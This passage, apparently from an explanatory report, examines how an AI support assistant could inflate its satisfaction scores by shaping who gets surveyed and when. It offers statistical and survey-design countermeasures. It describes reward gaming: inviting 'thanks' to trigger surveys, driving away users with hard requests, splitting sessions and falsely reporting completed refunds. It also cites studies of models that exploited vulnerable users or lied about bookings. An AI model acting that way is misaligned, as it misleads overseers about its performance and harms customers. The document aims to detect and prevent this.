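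The size of the effect depends on how often the first exchange triggers a survey. Suppose 1,000 customers each ask an easy question, which goes well 90% of the time, and then make a hard request in the same week, which goes well 40% of the time. Everyone who sees a survey answers it, and the hard request always triggers one unless the limit blocks it. If half of the easy exchanges trigger a survey, 500 customers rate an easy exchange and 500 rate a hard one, and 65% of the ratings are good. If the assistant ends every easy exchange with a question that draws a "thanks", which triggers the survey, all 1,000 customers rate the easy exchange and 90% of the ratings are good, even though the assistant handles both kinds of request no better than before.

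A frequency limit doesn't favour good ratings by itself. If every exchange has the same chance of being good, regardless of what came before, the first one to trigger a survey is no more likely to be good than later ones, and the average rating is the same with or without the limit. The limit helps an assistant's score when easy questions tend to come first, or when the assistant can tell that a problem is coming. For example, a shop's assistant might see that a parcel is late before the customer does.

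The limit can also cover more than one kind of message. In an example from Oracle's *Frequency and Recency Limits*, a customer gets two surveys after support staff solve one problem on Monday and another on Tuesday. The two surveys use up a limit of two messages in seven days, so the customer doesn't get a mailing planned for Thursday. Oracle's software runs the same check before it sends a survey.

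In some paid versions of Formbricks, users can also open a survey by clicking a feedback button. The click bypasses the usual limits but still starts the waiting period for other surveys on the shared clock. An assistant that pointed pleased users to the button would therefore block their automatic surveys for a week.

App developers already time their review requests for moments when users are likely to be happy. According to Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews*, a user sees the review prompt at most three times in 365 days, and the developer can decide when the app displays it. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* recommends asking when users are most likely to feel satisfied, such as after they complete a task. This is sensible advice for getting good reviews, but a company that timed surveys this way to measure its own assistant would get an inflated score.

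Fin sends another survey after a second positive reply, but this only partly solves the problem. A customer whose follow-up question goes badly is unlikely to reply positively, so the earlier rating may stand in the cases where it most needs changing.

### What an assistant could do to change who qualifies

An assistant that handled hard requests curtly would produce the shift in the fifth-session example. No published experiment shows an assistant learning to do this to raise its ratings. The nearest result comes from the simulated news recommender built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in which an outer process that selected the best performers made the mix of users change faster.

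Refusing a hard request could also drive the user away, or end the conversation before it has enough messages to trigger a survey. The evidence from live products is indirect. Cursor's Composer avoided bad scores by not doing work it might get wrong, but there's no sign that it learned to make users leave.

An assistant could also hand difficult users to a human, but those users may still rate the assistant. Intercom, for example, lets a handover trigger the survey for Fin, its AI agent. Nobody has published evidence of an AI agent that learned to hand people over to protect its rating.

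The evidence is strongest for assistants giving extra attention to users who are likely to react. If an assistant can recognise these users, training can reward it for pleasing them in particular, and they may then be the ones who come back often enough to get a survey.

### Training that singles out a few users

Williams and colleagues ran what appears to be the first experiment on whether user feedback teaches a language model to treat some users differently. In it, a user told a chatbot therapist about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. The chatbot replied once, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the reply.

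The researchers made some of these simulated users "gameable", meaning that they gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged the harmful desire. The other users preferred sound advice. Each conversation also included background on the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the background didn't mention gullibility, as long as it included some detail that correlated with how a user rated.

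Even a group this small can affect training. Suppose good feedback scores 1 and bad feedback scores −1, gameable users approve only of encouragement, and all other users approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.96 points, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Encouraging only the gameable 2% and giving everyone else sound advice earns 1. That is only 0.04 points more than sound advice for everyone, but it doesn't worsen feedback from the other 98%. On a dashboard, approval would rise from 98% to 100%.

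Williams and colleagues then tried two kinds of safeguard. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests, which measure flattery and toxicity, were already a poor guide, since the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were gameable.

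The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one that trained against the harmful conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. An assistant that talks users out of a task it can't complete may be harder to catch than one that lies, since a customer eventually finds out that a ticket doesn't exist.

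The experiment has three important limitations as evidence about surveys. Every simulated user gave feedback, so the model couldn't affect who was asked. The model learned about users from a written description, whereas a deployed assistant would usually have to infer this information from the conversation, an account record or its memory of earlier sessions. The feedback was also simulated, so the 2% isn't an estimate of how many real people would reward harmful advice.

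Later work shows that many newer models also use what customers reveal about themselves, at least when someone gives the models a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as company chat assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended, then told it to get the customer to choose the other one. In one case, a customer asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher and mentioned that money was extremely tight. A model that had always recommended the refund now used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

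Each message had a matched version that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." The researchers compared the two to measure whether the goal made the model exploit a weakness more than its opposite. In nine models with downloadable weights, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. There was no effect for customers with nobody to talk to, and the models exploited a lack of knowledge slightly less than its opposite.

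Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions. The other models' behaviour depended on the instructions. The nine downloadable models pushed the chosen option in 54% of replies when told the goal, and in 69% when they were also promised 100 points for success and told to consider what the customer wanted and feared.

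These models were following an instruction, so the study doesn't show that training on ratings produces the same behaviour. It is more relevant to a company that tells its assistant to keep satisfaction scores high. Such an assistant might pay special attention to customers who seem easy to please, even if it was never trained on ratings, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test that kind of goal.

Ratings may not expose the problem either. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the adviser as helpful.

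### Who gives ratings

An assistant gains from changing who gets the survey only if different people give different ratings, and people do rate even the same thing differently. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues, 2023) studied Piki, an app that plays 30-second music clips. Users had to rate each clip before they could hear the next, so almost everyone who heard a song rated it.

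The researchers compared each rating with the same user's average for other songs and with other users' average for the same song. Before February 2021, the link with the user's average was about four times as strong as the link with the song's. A song's score could therefore depend more on who had heard it than on how good it was. Part of this may be real enjoyment, since some people like more songs than others, but either way a song scored higher if it reached generous raters.

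The app then made people wait before they could rate. The "dislike" button unlocked after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. People became more critical, and those who had liked every song stopped doing so. The user's average rating still mattered more than the song's, but the factor was now about 2.4.

In a later randomised trial, Shahout and colleagues changed only the wait for the "like" button. A longer wait reduced likes, but some users waited a few more seconds and gave a super-like instead. So the design of a rating screen can reduce differences between raters but also distort the ratings in a new way.

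When rating is voluntary, the users who rate may differ greatly from those who don't. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that people who are unhappy with an AI product are more likely to give feedback. In one deployed product they cite, 34% of the feedback was positive, but a corrected estimate put the share of satisfactory interactions at 83%. By the odds rule, a user would have to be about nine times as likely to give feedback after a bad interaction as after a good one.

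If that estimate is right, an assistant could raise its score from 34% towards 83% by discouraging complaints, without giving better answers. But the 83% comes from a statistical model. Morandi and Viswanathan used simulated feedback to test their method against known answers. The method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth when they supplied rough figures for how often people give positive feedback and how much more often they give negative feedback. Without those figures, similar models missed by 22 to 33 points.

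How often people use a chatbot may matter as well. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, in which daily users were somewhat more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The link was weak, and the paper states that the sample isn't representative of ChatGPT's users. About a third of the respondents who had given no feedback through the interface hadn't known they could.

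These two findings are about buttons that users press without being asked. A prompt that appears on the screen might get answers from a wider group, so a company can't infer from either finding how its own survey is biased.

### Schools that kept low scorers away from the test

Schools face a similar incentive when a government judges them by the average score of the pupils who sit a test. A school can't move the test date, but it can affect who is present. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006), the economist David Figlio examined whether Florida schools used suspensions to do this after the state attached high stakes to its tests.

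Low-scoring pupils might get longer suspensions because they misbehave more seriously. To account for this, Figlio compared pupils suspended over the same incident, such as two pupils in one fight. He had 41,803 incidents with two suspended pupils who both had a test score from the year before. If one got a longer suspension than the other, the seriousness of the incident was less likely to be the reason.

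Schools punished the lower-scoring pupil more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the test, and only in grades where the test had high stakes for the school. A general dislike of weak pupils can't easily explain this pattern. According to the University of Florida's *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006), a long suspension makes a low-scoring pupil more likely to miss both the exam and the make-up dates, which raises the school's average.

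As with the hospitals, the people in charge knew the rule and could plan around it, so the case doesn't show how likely an AI system is to behave this way. It does show that ordinary decisions, each with a plausible reason, can change who gets measured. The pattern wouldn't be visible in a single suspension or a single curt reply to a difficult customer.

### Telling steering from ordinary attrition

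The 93% in the fifth-session example could arise without any influence by the assistant. If a competitor cut its prices, dissatisfied users would be the first to switch. The assistant might also be bad at hard requests for reasons unrelated to ratings. It would then drive people away and raise its score, but changing the survey wouldn't make it better at those requests.

Research on Chile's national school test offers a way to separate these explanations. In *Beyond Exclusion*, Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet (2026) used daily attendance records to compare pupils in tested grades with pupils in other grades. In 2015, the test had almost no effect on total attendance among second graders, but attendance fell by about 8 percentage points among the tenth of pupils with the lowest marks and rose by about 3 among the tenth with the highest. Similarly, a company that tracks only how many people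 get its survey could miss a change in who gets it.

Chile also runs a trial version of the test, with nearly identical procedures but no consequences for the school. Bennett and colleagues found that it had no effect on attendance at any level of performance, which suggests that the stakes caused the shift and that weak pupils weren't simply avoiding an exam. By about sixth grade, the high-stakes test no longer kept low performers away.

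Finally, they predicted how many pupils would have attended each school if the test day had been an ordinary day, and compared this with the actual number. About 20% of schools showed a pattern that looked strategic. Those schools were three times as likely to be at risk of closure, although they had a similar share of disadvantaged pupils. Other schools had low attendance because of the pupils they served, and a blanket penalty for low attendance would have punished them too.

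A company could adapt this method, but it would need a measure of difficulty that the assistant can't affect. In the Chilean schools, pupils' grades served this purpose. A company could instead group users by whether their first message, sent before the assistant has replied, makes an easy or a hard request. It could then use data on past users to predict how many in each group would normally return for a fifth session, and look for versions of the assistant that lose far more of the hard-request group than predicted. With about 1,250 hard-request users per version, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their return rate from 30% to 25%.

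That comparison would show that a version drives people away, but not that it learned to do so from ratings. To test that, the company needs its own version of the no-stakes test. It would start with two identical copies of the assistant and survey users of both at the fifth session, but train only one copy on the answers. If both copies lose the same share of users with hard requests, the ratings didn't cause the loss. If the copy trained on ratings loses more, the company should check whether the training merely made it worse at hard problems. It could, for example, compare the copy's answers to the same requests in a user's fourth session, before the survey, and sixth session, after it. An assistant that is just worse at those problems should do about equally badly in both.

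## Survey rules that the system cannot move

Comparing versions of an assistant can reveal that something has influenced its ratings, but a company can also redesign the survey so that the assistant has less to influence. Adding a random draw doesn't help if the draw comes after the trigger, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

In the running example, 700 of 1,000 users would give a 5 and 300 would give a 2, but only 420 of the good sessions and 60 of the bad ones produce a rating. Surveying a random 10% of those 480 at the firing event leaves the average at about 4.625, because the sample represents only sessions that the assistant has already helped to select. If the software instead picks a random 10% of all 1,000 sessions as they begin and gets a rating from each, it collects about 70 fives and 30 twos, which average 4.1, the same as the average across all 1,000 users.

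### Choosing sessions at the start

The software can make the draw when the user's first message arrives, before the assistant replies, so nothing the assistant does later in the session can change the result. This removes the selection effect only if the software requests a rating for every session it picks and the users answer. If it waits for a "thanks" before asking, the survey again misses the customers who gave up, and the average goes back to 4.625.

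The software must also hide its choice of sessions from the assistant. If the assistant can read that choice in the session data, training on the ratings could make it more careful in the picked sessions. The score would then be accurate for those sessions but too high for the rest. Storing the choice in a separate system prevents this and takes very little work.

The company should pick sessions to survey at random from a list, so that a session's length doesn't affect its chance of being picked. If the company instead picks random moments and surveys whoever is chatting, longer sessions are more likely to be picked, and the assistant can change the sample by stretching sessions. Suppose that of 1,000 sessions, 800 are easy and last 5 minutes, while 200 are hard and last 20. Each group fills 4,000 minutes, so half of the people surveyed have hard problems, although only a fifth of the sessions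 are hard. If the assistant stretches the easy sessions to 10 minutes, the hard ones fall to a third of the survey.

Drawing the survey sample at the start of a session still misses people whom the assistant drove away in earlier sessions. Emailing a random set of new users on day 30, whether or not they still use the product, would include them. But the company has to wait a month for each result, and some recipients will barely remember the product.

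### Asking by the clock

The survey question also has to arrive at a time that nothing in the chat can change, such as 24 hours after the user's first message. If the session is over by then, the company can ask by email or text message. With a fixed time, the system can no longer make the question arrive sooner by ending the chat early or getting the user to say "thanks".

Even when a survey goes out at a fixed time, the customer may not yet know whether the assistant solved the problem. If a refund takes five days to arrive, an assistant that falsely reports one may still get a good rating after 24 hours. The delay has to be longer than the customer needs to find out, which is a short time for a phone signal and perhaps a week for a refund. In Advani's telecom tasks, where customers could check at once, false success was rare. The company can set the delay by product or by the customer's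 first message. It shouldn't use a label that the assistant assigns, because the assistant could then choose a shorter delay.

HCAHPS, the official survey of US hospital patients, works much like this. According to CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the survey goes to a random sample of adult patients between 48 hours and six weeks after they leave the hospital, for example by mail or phone. Many hospitals hire an outside company, such as PRC, to run it. PRC asks its clients to send complete, unaltered discharge records, then itself removes ineligible patients and assigns random numbers to the rest. Fields Research's *Roles and Responsibilities* adds that a hospital that leaves patients off the list must report its total discharges for the month and how many patients it left off in each category.

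A hospital has little chance to choose who rates it, but it still decides when to discharge a patient, and the survey is timed from discharge. A company that times its survey from the user's first message avoids this weakness.

Sending the survey later has drawbacks. The company needs contact details, which an anonymous web chat may not collect. An email may draw fewer answers than a card in the chat window, and the new scores won't be comparable with the old ones. The assistant can still affect who answers, for instance by telling pleased customers to look out for tomorrow's email. A company can forbid this and search the transcripts for mentions of the survey, but it can't make unhappy customers as willing to reply as happy ones.

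### Deciding where a session ends

A random draw of sessions is fair only if the assistant can't change what counts as a session. In Copilot Studio, for example, an agent can end a session by escalating, so its actions can affect how much weight a conversation has in the draw.

If an assistant splits each of the 700 good conversations into two sessions and leaves the 300 bad ones whole, there are 1,700 sessions, of which 1,400 are good. A random draw from these sessions gives an average rating of 4.47, although the average conversation would still get 4.1.

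The company can instead define sessions by time. If a session starts with the user's first message and ends 24 hours later, neither a goodbye nor an escalation changes the number of sessions. However, a customer who asks about two orders in one day gets one survey for both and may rate only the more memorable one.

Letting users end a session by closing the window or pressing "new chat" is closer to what people mean by a conversation. But an assistant can encourage them to end it, as Meta's chatbot learned to do by saying goodbye. Ending sessions by the clock prevents this, though the assistant can still affect whether the user starts another session on another day. Sampling users instead of sessions, and giving each user equal weight, removes that influence too.

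### Completion records that the agent can't write

If a company wants to survey customers only after a task is finished, the survey should be triggered by a record that the agent has no permission to edit, such as the payment provider's record of a refund or the carrier's scan of a delivered parcel. An agent that falsely reports a refund then gets no rating for it, because the report doesn't trigger a survey.

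This works only for tasks that leave such a record, such as a refund, and not for tasks like explaining a confusing bill. The record also has to match what the customer wanted, since a payment log shows that money went out but not that the amount was right.

Even a perfect completion record leaves out the failures. In the earlier example based on Advani's results, the 221 customers in every 1,000 who didn't get what they asked for would not be surveyed. An agent could also protect its score by turning down tasks it might fail.

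The record of how each task ended is more useful for checking survey answers than for triggering the survey. The company can choose which sessions to survey when they begin, send each survey after a fixed delay, and then look up how the task ended. Among customers whose refund never went out, the share who gave a 5 would roughly indicate how many didn't know that yet. If that share is large, the delay is too short.

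### Counting silence

Many people won't answer a survey, however carefully a company chooses whom to ask and when. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied what it means when eBay buyers don't rate a seller after a purchase. On average, more than 99% of a seller's ratings were positive, so buyers could learn almost nothing from that percentage. Nosko and Tadelis instead divided the number of positive ratings by the number of all transactions, so that a buyer who left no rating counted against the seller. This measure averaged about 64% and varied far more between sellers.

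The silence was informative. Buyers who had bought from sellers who scored higher on the new measure were more likely to buy on eBay again. The researchers then ran a field experiment in which eBay's search results gave more prominence to sellers who scored well on it. Buyers who saw those results were more likely to come back than buyers who saw the usual ones. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) says the underlying problem is that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience, which makes it hard to estimate the average experience from ratings alone.

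Of the 1,000 sessions, 420 received positive ratings, so the eBay measure is 42%. If the assistant keeps customers in all the bad sessions from responding, the ordinary average rises from 4.625 to 5.0, but the eBay measure stays at 42%, so the assistant no longer gains anything by doing this.

The assistant can still gain by getting more happy customers to answer. If it raises the rating rate in good sessions from 60% to 80%, the figure rises to 56% even though its answers are no better. The eBay sellers couldn't see their score on the new measure, so they had little reason to try to raise it, but training a system on such a measure would reward it for doing so. Counting silence is therefore safer in a survey sent on a fixed schedule, where the assistant has less influence over who replies.

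The 42% is also not a satisfaction rate, since 70% of these users were satisfied. Silence may also mean something different in an AI product than on eBay. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that unhappy users of AI products are more likely than happy ones to give feedback. The measure is better for comparing versions of one assistant whose users respond in similar ways.

The U.S. Congress' *Every Student Succeeds Act* uses a milder version of the same idea. States must test at least 95% of all public-school students and of each subgroup. When a state calculates the share of students who are proficient, it must divide by 95% of the students or by the number who took the test, whichever is greater.

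If a school has 1,000 students and 700 would pass, its pass rate is 70% when everyone takes the test. If 200 of the other students are absent, the rate among those present is 87.5%, but the law's calculation gives 700 out of 950, or 73.7%. A school that keeps weak students out with suspensions, as Figlio found in Florida, therefore gains much less. It can still gain a little, because the absence of just 50 weak students raises the rate from 70% to 73.7%. The separate floor for subgroups prevents a state from meeting the requirement by testing nearly everyone except, say, students with disabilities.

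A company can promise to ask 95% of the users it has selected, including 95% of those whose first message was a hard request, but it can't promise that 95% will answer. If 10% respond, dividing by 95% of users would produce nearly the same measure as on eBay.

### What the missing ratings leave possible

Counting every silent user as dissatisfied is a harsh assumption. A company can instead work out the whole range of results that the missing answers would allow. Let *r* be the share of users who answer, *a* the satisfied share among them, and *q* the satisfied share among the users who stay silent. Then:

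full share = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

The survey reveals *r* and *a* but not *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 eligible sessions get an answer and 90 of those answers are positive. A dashboard would show 90%, but the share of all 1,000 sessions with a satisfied user could be anywhere from 9%, if all 900 users who didn't answer were dissatisfied, to 99%, if they were all satisfied. With 500 answers, 450 of them positive, the dashboard would still show 90%, but the range would narrow to between 45% and 95%.

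The width of the range equals the share of users who didn't answer, so collecting more ratings at the same response rate doesn't narrow it. Dominitz and Manski (2024) make this point in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, using a *New York Times*/Siena College poll on the 2024 US presidential election. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 of them (about 1.4%) took part. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. Without assuming anything about the people who didn't answer, Dominitz and Manski put the result at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

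Assumptions can narrow that range. If the pollster assumes that Trump's support among the silent voters was between 30% and 70%, the margin falls to 19.7 points. A company could make a similar assumption about its silent customers, but it would have to defend that assumption, which is harder when an assistant influences who stays silent.

The lower end of the range is the eBay measure, positive ratings divided by all sessions. An assistant that keeps unhappy users from leaving ratings raises the upper end but doesn't change the lower one. So a company that publishes the full range will see it widen when those ratings disappear, whereas the usual average would go up.

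These bounds account for missing answers but not wrong ones. If a customer gives a 5 because they haven't yet discovered a false success, the calculation counts them as satisfied. The 1,000 also has to include every session the company cares about, not just those where the prompt appeared.

Following up with a few of the silent users is often a better use of money than collecting more easy answers. Suppose the company with 100 answers phones a random 100 of its 900 silent users, and 80 of them respond, 48 positively. The satisfied share among silent users is then between 48% and 68%, and the overall range shrinks from 9–99% to about 52–70%. Because the calls reached only a small sample, chance adds up to about 9 percentage points of uncertainty at each end, but the range is still far narrower than before.

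### Weighting the ratings that arrive

Statisticians often correct for uneven response by giving more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond. If a session had a 20% chance of producing a rating, its rating counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 sessions. If it had a 60% chance, the rating counts as about 1.67. In the running example, the 420 fives then stand for 700 sessions and the 60 twos for 300, and the weighted average is exactly 4.1.

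But the company doesn't know those chances, because they depend on how satisfied each user was, which is what it is trying to measure. It has to estimate them from logged data, such as the user's first message or the length of the chat.

Medical researchers have a closely related problem. Patients tend to see a doctor when they feel ill, so their records contain too many measurements from days when they were ill. In *Why recommended visit intervals should be extracted when conducting longitudinal analyses*, Garrett, Patel and colleagues (2024) cite a study of new mothers with HIV in which ignoring this doubled the estimated prevalence of pneumonia. Researchers usually correct for it by estimating each patient's *visit intensity*, the rate at which someone with that history would come in at that moment, and weighting each measurement by the inverse of that rate.

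The method assumes what *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) calls visiting at random. Whether a patient visits now must be unrelated to how ill they are now, given everything already on record. For a survey, this means that among sessions with the same log so far, satisfied and dissatisfied users must be equally likely to give a rating. A survey that follows a "thanks" breaks this assumption, because "thanks" is a sign of satisfaction.

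An example shows how an assistant can defeat the weights. A company logs whether each user's first request is easy or hard. Of its 500 easy sessions, 90% are good, and of its 500 hard ones, 50% are good, so 70% are good overall. In both columns of the table, users rate 60% of easy sessions and 20% of hard ones, but in the right-hand column, the assistant invites a "thanks" from people with hard problems mainly when they seem pleased.

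| | Rating depends only on the type of request | Assistant also favours pleased users with hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from easy sessions | 270 good, 30 bad | 270 good, 30 bad |
| Ratings from hard sessions | 50 good, 50 bad | 75 good, 25 bad |
| Good share, unweighted | 80% | 86% |
| Good share, weighted | 70% | 82.5% |
| True good share | 70% | 70% |

Both columns have the same response rates and therefore the same weights. The weights give the right answer in the left column but are wrong by 12.5 points in the right. From the ratings alone, the company can't tell whether the assistant has become better at hard problems or better at choosing whom to ask. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) state more generally, in *Sensitivity Analysis for Trials with Irregular and Informative Assessment Times*, that the observed data alone can't show whether the timing of assessments is related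 to the outcome. According to Garrett and colleagues, no existing method handles every case in which the two are related.

Weighting also fails when some sessions have no chance of a rating. On Copilot Studio's default path, a user who answers "No" to "Did that answer your question?" never sees the satisfaction question. No rating can represent those users, because their weight would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Statisticians call the requirement that everyone has some chance of selection *positivity*.

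Very small chances also cause problems, because a rating that had a 0.5% chance of being collected counts as 200 sessions and can move the whole average. Stefan and Pullenayegum (2025), in *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data*, simulated studies in which patients visited irregularly and dropped out for reasons related to their health. With 200 patients, 20% dropout and a weak link to health, 94% of the weighting method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With 80% dropout and a strong link, only 69% did. Capping the largest weights made the estimates steadier but more biased.

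Stefan and Pullenayegum also applied their method to a large trial of depression treatments. Patients who weren't improving were among those who left early, so an analysis that ignored dropout slightly overstated how much patients improved. The correction relied on the trial's records of when and why people left. Stefan and Pullenayegum note that their method can't deal with unrecorded dropout. Dropout in a chat is usually unrecorded, because the user just stops typing.

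Logging when each visit is due can help. Garrett and colleagues used doctors' notes to find when each of 149 children with a rare autoimmune disease was supposed to return. The recommended intervals between visits explained 78% of the variation in the actual ones. A recommendation made at one visit can't depend on how the child feels at the next, so a visit that follows it is fairly safe to use. Visits that come much earlier or later than recommended are less safe.

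A company that keeps an event-triggered survey could copy this by recording, at the user's first message, when a clock-timed survey would have appeared. If most prompts appear close to that planned time, the assistant has little room to influence the timing. If prompts in some kinds of session mostly appear early, the company knows which sessions to examine. But the record doesn't correct the scores by itself, and it provides no information about users who never see a prompt.

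If the company can't justify the weights, it can at least show how much the result depends on them. Gao and colleagues use a single number to describe how far unobserved outcomes differ from observed ones among people with the same history. For a yes-or-no rating with no logged history, multiplying the raters' odds of being satisfied by this number gives the silent users' odds. In the running example, 420 raters are satisfied and 60 aren't, so their odds are 7 to 1. If the silent users have the same odds, the full satisfied share is 87.5%. If their odds are half as high, it is 82%, and if they are a sixth as high, it is 70%, the true share in this example. As the multiplier goes towards zero or infinity, the result approaches the worst-case limits of 42% and 94%.

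The company still has to decide which multipliers are believable. Gao and colleagues suggest starting with limits on the average that experts find plausible and working backwards to the multipliers. A random sample of silent users, like the one in the phone example, would give a firmer basis for the decision.

### Testing whether influence remains

A company may want to keep its event-triggered survey, because it is cheap and quick, and use a clock-timed survey only as a check. It would randomly assign each session to one of two groups at the first message. One group gets the survey at the usual event, and the other gets the same question at a time set by the clock. The assistant must not be able to tell which group a session is in.

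The two average ratings will almost certainly differ, even if the assistant influences neither survey. People who say "thanks" are happier than people who don't, and people may answer an emailed survey differently than a card in a chat. The relevant measure is the change in this gap when the company releases a new version of the assistant, because a stable difference between the two surveys cancels out.

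In the earlier selection example, the event-triggered score rose from 4.33 under last month's version to 4.625 under the new one, only because fewer unhappy users gave ratings. If everyone in the clock group answers, its score is 4.1 under both versions. The gap between the two groups' scores grows from 0.23 to about 0.53, which suggests that who gets the survey, or when, has changed rather than the service.

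Detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two groups takes about 1,570 ratings in each, if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the company wants an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level. The formula is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

That is enough to compare the two surveys for one version. Measuring how the gap changes between versions involves four averages instead of two, so the company needs twice as many ratings in each group, or about 3,140. Larger changes take far fewer ratings to detect. The 0.29-point change in the example would take about 580 per group, even though those ratings are more spread out.

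A wider gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the assistant is influencing the trigger. A new version might give better answers only to customers who would have said "thanks" anyway, which would raise the event-triggered score faster than the clock-set one without any such influence. The company can check by comparing how often the survey fires after easy and hard first messages. If it fires less often after hard requests than it used to, while an independent record shows that the assistant solves as many of them as before, influence over the trigger becomes the more likely explanation.

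An unchanged gap doesn't prove that the system has no influence, either. The older version may already have had the same influence, so it helps to include a version that nobody trained or chose using ratings. Differences in who answers the clock-set survey could also hide a change. Asking everyone in the event-triggered group again at the clock-set time would help separate the effect of when people are asked from the effect of who answers, though some people will remember their first rating and repeat it.

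### What it costs to ask

All of these checks need people to answer questions they didn't ask for, and companies worry about annoying them. Amazon tested this on a voice assistant by dividing a random sample of 50,000 customers into two groups (Deng and Murari, 2021, *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*). Customers in one group sometimes heard a question such as "did that answer your question?" after a request, at a rate below 1%, while the others never did.

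After three, six and eight weeks, the groups hardly differed in how often people used the assistant, how many came back the next day or how often they complained unprompted. The only statistically significant difference was at three weeks, when a satisfaction score was 0.02% lower among customers who weren't asked. That is too small to matter and, with so many comparisons, could easily be due to chance.

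This is good evidence that an occasional question does little harm, but it can't show that asking after every session would be harmless. To study more frequent requests, Deng and Murari analyzed a month of ordinary usage data, with more than 34,000 requests for feedback, using a statistical model to adjust for differences between customers. Asking more than once a week at first raised the chance of an answer, perhaps because people got used to the question. The chance began to fall at around three questions a week among the least active customers, but hadn't fallen at five a week among the most active. Since nobody assigned these rates at random, other differences between customers may explain part of the pattern.

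If the pattern is real, frequent surveys would create their own selection effect, because the least active customers would stop answering first. Those customers may include the people an assistant has disappointed.

The same data suggest easier ways to get answers. Yes-or-no questions drew more replies than requests for a number, and people replied less at night and at weekends. A company can avoid those hours without giving the assistant any influence, as long as it fixes the schedule in advance.

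Deng and Murari counted silence, irrelevant replies and "stop" as non-responses, but also note that annoyed customers say things like "shut up" or an angry "stop". A company that drops all of these from its average loses some of its clearest signs of dissatisfaction, though it can be hard to tell whether the person is angry about the answer or the survey question. The company can avoid guessing by keeping these replies in a separate category and reporting how often they occur.

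The share of sessions that need a survey request for these checks depends mostly on the size of the product. With a 10% response rate, 3,140 clock-set ratings take about 31,400 requests per version. An assistant with 10 million sessions a month would need requests in about 0.6% of one month's sessions to check two versions, which is within the range that Amazon tested. A support desk with 5,000 chats a month would need more than six months per version, even if it put every chat in the clock group. It would do better to look for larger changes, or to phone a few dozen randomly chosen customers who never answered the survey.

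## Training objectives that do not reward moving the trigger

A company that trains its assistant on survey ratings can also change what the training rewards. It has to decide how to score a session that ends without a rating, and how much credit each message gets for what happens later. Nobody has published a test of these remedies on customer surveys, so the evidence comes from mathematical proofs, small simulated tasks and a few experiments with language models.

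### What a finished episode is worth

In reinforcement learning, an *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, and the system learns to maximise the total reward it collects during it. No reward arrives after the episode ends, which amounts to scoring everything afterwards as zero. A score of zero is better than a run of negative rewards and worse than a run of positive ones, so it isn't neutral.

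*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a three-state test for this problem. The agent starts in state 0 and always moves to state 1. From there it can return to state 0 or go on to state 2, which ends the episode. The episode also ends after 10 moves. In one version each move earns a point, and in the other each move loses a point. The quickest exit takes two moves, for a total of 2 or −2, while going back and forth for all 10 moves gives 10 or −10. A good agent should therefore keep going back and forth in the first version and take the quickest exit in the second.

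The researchers gave this test to programs that must work out the reward from an expert's behaviour. They tried three implementations of one popular imitation method. Two matched the expert when moves earned points but did worse than random choice when moves lost points, and the third did the reverse. Another program learned from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, which is closer to learning from user feedback. It did not take into account that some of those behaviours ended the episode, so it learned nothing about endings and kept its random initial preference about them.

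A chatbot can have the same bias. Suppose its reward is the sum of a quality score between 0 and 1 for each message. Six mediocre messages at 0.4 total 2.4 and two good ones at 0.9 total only 1.8, so the chatbot gets more reward for prolonging the chat. If the company subtracts 1 from every score to discourage long chats, six good messages at 0.9 now total −0.6 and one curt message at 0.6 totals −0.4, so the chatbot gets more reward for dismissing the customer.

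Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had already shown how strong this bias can be. They gave a simulated hopping robot the same positive reward for every step, whatever it did. It reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright kept the episode going. Their repair adds a state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and learns a reward for that state too. The value of the last step becomes:

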